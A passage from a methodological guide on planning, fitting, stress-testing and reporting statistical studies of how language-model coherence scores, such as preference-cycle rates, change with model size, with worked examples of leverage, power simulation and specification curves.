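Here n is the number of models, x is a model's position on the capability axis, and x̄ is the average position. With models of 1, 3, 8, 14 and 400 billion parameters on a logarithmic axis, the largest has a leverage of 0.84. If its coherence score rises by 10 points, the fitted line at that size rises by 8.4 points. The largest model therefore tends to lie close to the line, so its small residual is not evidence that it follows the trend of the others.

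Across the ten models in the table from Imran and colleagues, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient rises by 0.120 per tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval of about 0.085 to 0.155. The smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models account for 56% of the spread in log parameter count, measured by squared distance from the average. Without them, the slope is still positive at 0.102, but the estimate is much less precise, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.18, and the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.80.

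Weighting each model by 1/s², where s is the standard error of its score, can also give a few models too much influence. A model with a standard error of 0.2 points would count about 12 times as much as one with 0.7. The models that are cheapest to test would dominate the trend, because researchers can afford more answers from them. Most of the scatter around a trend line comes from real differences between models, so the weights should account for those differences too. If they have a standard deviation τ, the right weight is 1/(τ² + s²). With τ at 5 points, the more precise model deserves only about 2% more weight than the other.

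### Equally good fits and extrapolation

A more thorough search for the best-fitting curve does not settle how the curve continues beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for all the scaling laws that fit a set of results almost equally well. They rewrote the usual formula so that increasing any parameter can only raise the predicted error within the range of the data. Within any box of parameter values, the prediction is then lowest when every parameter is at its minimum and highest when every parameter is at its maximum. Their program discards boxes that cannot contain a better fit than the best one so far, and splits the rest until no remaining box could improve the fit by more than a chosen amount.

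They applied it to four published sets of training runs. The standard search had stopped at fits whose loss, the measure of misfit being minimised, was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Other curves fitted the same runs at least as well, but the compute they implied was needed to reach a given level of error differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. The full range could be wider, because their search for these extreme curves may have missed some.

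Better optimisation does not remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute required. Such differences arise far beyond the data, in this case at 300 times the largest amount of compute in the fit. The curves nearly coincide within the range of the data, so a slope across the models tested is much safer than a forecast for larger ones.

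One of the four real datasets has 149 runs, while a coherence study may have ten or twenty models from several companies. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its data even a conventional scaling law remains accurate. A coherence study that makes a forecast should at least plot several curves that fit about equally well and give the range of their predictions.

Ratios are especially risky to extrapolate. In the earlier example of error-incoherence, suppose the large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one, and each further tenfold increase again divides the bias term by six and the variance by two. Hägele and colleagues also consider the possibility that part of the bias may never go away if developers train for a slightly wrong objective. The last column represents this by adding a constant 0.01 to the bias term.

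| Relative size | Error-incoherence, bias falls to zero | Error-incoherence, some bias remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

If the bias falls to zero, the few remaining failures of very large models are almost all inconsistent, but if some bias remains, most of their failures eventually come from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Error-incoherence rises over the three smallest sizes in both cases, so results from those sizes alone might not be enough to predict which kind of failure to expect.

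## Planning, testing and reporting a trend study

A trend study allows so many reasonable analyses that a team choosing among them after seeing the results can often find a trend. It is safer to make the decisions in order and write most of them down before testing any model. The team first names its estimand, fixes the axis and the score, lists eligible models by a written rule, chooses families and simulates the study's power. It then collects answers, fits the planned regression, stress-tests the result and words the claim.

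### Decisions before collecting data

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a larger model of the same kind lowers the rate of preference cycles. Its estimand is the average within-family slope, in percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. The team therefore has to use parameter count as its axis, exclude closed models of unknown size, and treat the pooled slope as only a secondary result. A team advising customers would instead estimate the pooled association, use a composite index as its axis, and include closed models.

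The plan should also specify the questions, the number of repetitions, how to treat unreadable replies, and the scale of the score. The team can first try the questions on a few models to check that the best models don't reach the maximum score, as long as all the models used in this trial stay out of the final sample.

A written rule for which models are eligible keeps a team from picking those that fit its expectations. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) applied such a rule to publicly released sets of training results. Each release needed at least six model sizes and at least three levels of training text per parameter, with four or more sizes at each level. Ten releases from nine studies qualified, and most of the others failed because they had too few sizes. Its team published the log of screened releases and every amendment to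 the protocol, including one that replaced a planned test after finding no data for it.

Few commercial model families have six sizes, so the minimum for a coherence study has to be lower. A workable rule is at least three sizes from one generation, with the largest at least ten times the size of the smallest.

If more families qualify than the team can afford, it can choose those that will estimate the trend most precisely. Ruan and colleagues did this by considering every combination of whole families within a budget and calculating how large the prediction errors would be across all the models in their study. Their best set of 12 models came from four families, Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon. Those models are now old, but the method still works. It needs only capability scores, so a team can use it before measuring coherence.

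### Power by number of families

Power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if the trend is real. In a t-test on the slopes of k families, the t-statistic is

t = (mean slope / standard deviation of the slopes) × √k

If the mean slope across k model families equals the standard deviation of their slopes, the expected t is roughly √k. With five families, that is 2.24, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the result would be significant only if chance made the slopes unusually similar or steep. With ten families, it is 3.16, well above the 2.26 needed, and the power is 80%.

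| Mean slope divided by its standard deviation | Power with five families | Families needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 34 |
| 1 | 40% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 6 |
| 2 | 91% | 5 |

The standard deviation here includes noise in each slope as well as real differences between families. If τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes and σ is the scatter of models around their family's line, then

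variance of the estimated slopes = τ² + σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the logarithm of a model's size and the sum covers one family. Suppose the mean slope, τ and σ are all 1 percentage point. For a family with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the sum is 0.41, so the variance is 1 + 2.45 = 3.45. For a family with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the sum is 2 and the variance only 1.5. A study would need about 29 families of the first kind for 80% power, but only about 14 of the second. A wide range of sizes within each family is therefore worth a lot.

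The ratio of the slopes' mean to their standard deviation is hard to guess in advance. For the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), the mean of the five slopes is more than ten times their standard deviation, so three similar families would have been plenty, but few other scores have such uniform slopes. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, warn that published effects are often inflated, so a study planned around them will be too small. They suggest planning for the smallest effect that would still matter. For cycle rates, this might be half a percentage point per tenfold increase in size, if a smaller change would not affect anyone's choice of model.

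### Simulating the study

The formula assumes that all families have the same sizes and equally noisy scores. When they differ, a team can simulate the study on a computer:

1. Draw a true slope for each family from a bell curve centred on the smallest trend of interest, and draw a general level of coherence for each company.
2. Calculate a score for each model from its actual size, so that a family with five sizes supplies five points and a family with three supplies three. Add random scatter for differences between models.
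3. Draw the number of cycles that each model would produce in the planned number of triads. If the axis is a benchmark score, add measurement error to that as well.
4. Run the planned analysis and record whether p is below 0.05.
5. Repeat the process 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

Power can fall a great deal when families cover a narrow range of model sizes or scores are noisy. In the example above, eight families would give 68% power if there were no scatter around their lines. With the scatter, power falls to about 51% if all eight run from 1 to 100 billion parameters, and to about a third if four of them run only from 1 to 8 billion.

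The simulation can also show whether money is better spent on families or on answers. If the true cycle rate is 5%, a test of 400 triads has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and the study would need about 19 of the wide families. With 4,000 triads it would need about 15, and with 40,000 about 14. Biologists face the same choice between studying more people and measuring more cells from each person. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* found in simulations that adding people was the best way to raise power. With more than 20 people, measuring more than 100 cells from each added little power.

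That study also compared a mixed-effects model, which analyses every cell while allowing for differences between people, with simply averaging each person's cells. Averaging was only slightly less powerful when everyone supplied the same number of cells, but the difference grew as the numbers became more unequal. Similarly, a t-test on family slopes gives a noisy slope as much weight as a precise one. A simulation of the planned study can show whether a random-slope regression would do better, or whether there are too few families to estimate its variances.

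The team should also run the simulation with a true slope of zero. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means the test is faulty. A harder check is to give the companies with the largest models higher coherence at every size, while size itself still has no effect. A pooled regression will then often show a trend, but the within-family analysis should still be wrong only 5% of the time.

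Power calculations are for planning a study. Kumle and colleagues advise against calculating power from the results afterwards, because the resulting value depends directly on the p-value and so adds no information.

### What each design can identify

Adding models will not help a study whose design cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of other things that change with it. Four designs are practical for most teams.

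| Design | What it identifies | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open suite with shared data | Effect of size or compute under one recipe | Free models, but the team needs its own processors | Base models only, many of them very small |
| One company's range of sizes | Association with size in that range | Fees for a few models | Training methods may change with size |
| Matched pairs | Effect of post-training or reasoning | At least two runs per model | No evidence about size |
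| Broad market sample | Pooled association, including closed models | About $800 for 20 models in one study | Size, company and date are mixed together |

Open model suites come closest to an experiment. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the Pythia suite to ten training runs at each of five sizes, all on the same data, with 154 saved checkpoints per run. The runs at each size differ only in their random seed, so a team can measure how much coherence varies between them and use that to set the scatter in a power simulation. But the largest model has 410 million parameters, and today's commercial models may behave quite differently.

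The Delphi suite, from the open project Marin, covers a wider range of scales. Its training compute runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and its largest model has 25 billion parameters, according to the page for one of the models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Marin trained models of different sizes with the same compute, so a coherence study could separate the effect of size from that of compute. None of the models has had post-training. Below about 10²¹ operations, their accuracy on standard benchmarks stays near chance, although the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. A forced-choice test might therefore return mostly noise, so a score based on probabilities, such as the BCC, would suit these models better.

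Small models are also harder to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many settings, such as different learning rates. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The team could see no scaling law when it tried four settings per size, and obtained an accurate one only when it tried 256. If a suite's developers tuned their small models poorly, bad settings may explain part of an apparent effect of size on coherence.

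Training a new suite of models at commercial sizes is beyond most budgets. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the cost of one 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, excluding earlier experiments. They released all the data and checkpoints, but for only two sizes, so Olmo 3 is more useful for studying the effects of post-training than the effects of size.

Matched pairs compare models with the same pretraining, so differences in size or original data cannot explain the result. Every comparison in the following two papers is of this kind. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and, for Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus, follows the change through each stage of post-training. Three versions of Olmo 3 7B start from the same base: one trained to reason at length, one trained for conversation, and one that went straight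 to reinforcement learning. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base model, a version trained on example answers and a version with further training.

Reasoning pairs work in the same way, but the number of models still limits what they can show. Ajayi and colleagues ran six models with reasoning both off and on, and reasoning raised strict monotonicity by an average of 11.3 points. Treating each model as one observation gives a 95% interval of about −4 to 27 points. Counting the three GPT-5.4 models as one family would reduce the average gain to 5.2 points.

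A range of model sizes from one company is cheap to test, but the models can differ in more than size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, for example, describes distilling only the smaller models. A market sample is the only one of the four designs that covers the leading closed models from many companies. But *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because commercial and research interests determine which ones exist, so even a complete survey of the market describes only what companies have chosen to build so far.

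### Collecting and fitting

The team should test all models over a short period with the same prompts, and record each model's exact version, the settings and the date, since companies can change a model without changing its name. It should also save every raw reply, because a later analyst may want to score unreadable answers differently.

The team should report the planned analysis first. It should also report both the pooled slope and the within-family slope, whichever is the main result, and the slope for each family. If there are few families, the team should calculate the p-value with a test designed for that situation. If the team has to depart from its plan, for instance because a company withdraws a model, it should say so and give the result of the original analysis where possible.

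### Stress tests

Leaving out any one of the five BCC families keeps the average slope between 0.106 and 0.111, so that trend does not depend on a single company. A stricter check uses the remaining families to predict the omitted one. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) fitted a scaling law to three families of models that handle images and used it to predict the fourth. Most predictions were close, but a few checkpoints deviated noticeably. In a coherence study, the remaining families may predict the omitted family's slope well but its overall level badly, which would point to a vendor effect.

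Replacing the benchmark or index used as the axis shows whether a result depends on that choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* recalculated its correlations using six other measures. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the logarithm of the cycle rate on questions from Quora. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LMArena publish rankings of models.

| Capability axis | Models | Correlation | Rank correlation |
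|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| The same, without strongly position-biased models | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| LMArena score | 20 | −0.70 | −0.63 |
| LMArena score, adjusted for writing style | 20 | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| GPQA Diamond, a science exam | 15 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
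| Release date | 20 | −0.69 | −0.57 |

The correlation has the same sign for every index, so the direction of the trend does not depend on which index is used. But release date correlates about as strongly as the main index, so we cannot tell from these models whether coherence is associated with capability or with newer training methods. The science exam has the strongest correlation but covers only 15 models, so a fair comparison would recalculate every correlation for those same 15. The results for the study's other set of tasks, from GDPval, are less secure because the correlation with release date is −0.41, just short of the 0.44 needed for significance with 20 independent models.

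The team should also repeat the fit with the score converted to log-odds or logarithms. If the sign of the slope changes, the result holds only for the measurement scale in the plan, and the team has to name that scale in its claim.

Refitting the trend without the smallest model, then without the largest, tests whether it is steady. In the earlier example of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and cycle rates of 12%, 7% and 4.5%, the slope is −3.75 points per tenfold increase in size. It is −5 without the largest model and −2.5 without the smallest, so the improvement slows with scale, which a single slope doesn't show. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found a similar weakness in a scaling law fitted to six model sizes. When the team left out the smallest size, the law's predictions for it were off by 33.4% on average, compared with 5.3% to 8.0% for the other sizes.

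For a claim about larger models, the relevant error is the error in predicting the largest model tested from the smaller ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) left out each of four model sizes in turn and used the error for the largest, with 680 million parameters, as its best estimate of extrapolation error. Its predictions for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters should therefore be at least that uncertain.

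### Predicting later models

Predicting the results of models that do not exist yet is the hardest test to pass by luck. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used to fit the curves. The curves extrapolated accurately to the new models on the tasks the team had chosen. Marin also registered a forecast for its largest Delphi model in advance, and the model's final loss was within 0.2% of it. But loss changes very smoothly with compute under a fixed recipe, so nobody should expect such accuracy when forecasting a cycle rate across different companies' models.

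A team that cannot wait for new models can fit its curve to older releases and test it on newer ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods. For each period, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of training compute would exceed, then counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, too many later models exceeded the estimated score, because developers were getting better results from the same compute.

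A coherence study can publish a 95% prediction interval for each future model. If the intervals are right and the new models are independent, the chance that three or more out of ten models fall outside their intervals is only about 1%. If most of the new models at every size are more coherent than predicted, something other than size has improved.

### Many tests and specification curves

A team with several scores, axes and subsets of models can easily run 20 tests. If no effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is usually lower for related tests, such as the same cycle rates plotted against two similar indices. But on average one test in 20 still gives a false positive, so the false positives tend to occur together, and five significant results from similar tests may all come from the same chance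 pattern in the data.

The simplest protection against false positives from running many tests is to name one main test in the plan and label the others exploratory. If several tests matter equally, the team can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) examined 63 correlations across 79 models and included a threshold of 0.05/63, or about 0.0008, in its power simulation. It concluded that the study could detect moderate to large associations but not small ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* recommends comparing individual models with a single overall test of whether any of them differ.

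Another approach is a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable analysis and shows all the results. Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for different ways of preparing data. A specification curve sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the choices that produced it. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) lists typical choices, including exclusion rules, the treatment of missing data and the variables to control for. Three capability axes, three scales for the score, two exclusion rules and two ways of handling reasoning would make 36 specifications.

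The 16 correlations in the table above form a specification curve, ranging from −0.82 to −0.43 with a median of −0.68. The weakest comes from excluding position-biased models and using ranks, so those choices matter more than the choice of index. But all 16 use the same answers from the same models, and none accounts for model family, so their agreement is not evidence against a vendor effect.

Larger curves need more organisation. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) split 960 combinations of decisions into six plots, according to the type of algorithm and the statistical test. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) drew curves for ten published papers and, for each one, marked the three decisions that most often overturned the result. Marking these decisions is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because it shows readers which choices they need to judge for themselves.

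Researchers disagree about how to read the curve as a whole. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an "estimate-centric" reading, which focuses on the estimates, from a "specification-centric" reading, which focuses on the choices behind them. It reports that scholars tend to favour the specification-centric reading. Adding five nearly identical capability indices would change the share of significant specifications without adding any evidence, which is a good reason not to treat that share as a probability.

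A multiverse can also include analyses that don't estimate the intended quantity. Suppose the estimand is the effect of size on coherence, and size affects coherence partly by making models more capable. Controlling for benchmark accuracy removes that part of the effect, so the smaller slope does not show that the trend is fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only specifications that fit a causal account someone is willing to defend. When it reanalysed three well-known multiverses this way, one finding of fragility held, another was reversed, and the instability in the third came from specifications that the causal account did not support. Pooled and within-family slopes likewise belong on separate curves, because they estimate different quantities.

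The team can test a whole specification curve at once by extending the within-family permutation test. After each shuffle, it refits every specification and compares the median slope with the one from the unshuffled data.

### What to report

Many scaling studies leave out details that readers need. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not explain how parameters or training operations were counted. The table lists the minimum to report in a coherence study, with the ten BCC models from Imran and colleagues as an example.

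| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average change in the BCC within a family, per tenfold increase in parameters |
| Models | 10, from 0.14 to 14.77 billion parameters |
| Families | 5, with two sizes each |
| Configurations | One per model, all base models |
| Exclusions | Sizes missing from the study's main table, including GPT-2 Large |
| Axis, source and date | Parameter count, from the study's table, July 2025 |
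| Pooled slope | 0.120 (95% interval 0.085 to 0.155) |
| Within-family slope | 0.108 (95% interval 0.098 to 0.119) |

The wording of the claim should then match the design.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One family | "The BCC is 0.681 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.505 for the 0.21-billion one." | "Coherence rises with scale." |
| Five families | "In five families of base models below 15 billion parameters, the BCC rises by about 0.11 per tenfold increase in size." | "Larger chatbots have more coherent beliefs." |
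| Market sample | "Among 20 models from ten companies, those with a higher capability index had fewer preference cycles." | "Making a model larger reduces its preference cycles." |

A team that studies five model families can also say that it expects a similar slope in other families of the same kind, if it reports the interval and explains how it chose the five. A sample of models on the market supports predictions about similar products sold at about the same time, but not about what would happen if one company trained a larger model.

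Null results also need careful interpretation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. It rightly calls this result inconclusive and estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

The interval also shows which trends a null result rules out. Suppose the cycle rate in five families changes by −0.9, −0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. The average is −0.2, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.4. The team can report that it found no clear trend and that the data are incompatible with an average fall of more than 0.8 points or a rise of more than 0.4. If the team's plan set 1 point as the smallest trend of interest, this is good evidence that families of this kind have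 no average trend that large, but the result would be inconclusive if the plan had set half a point.
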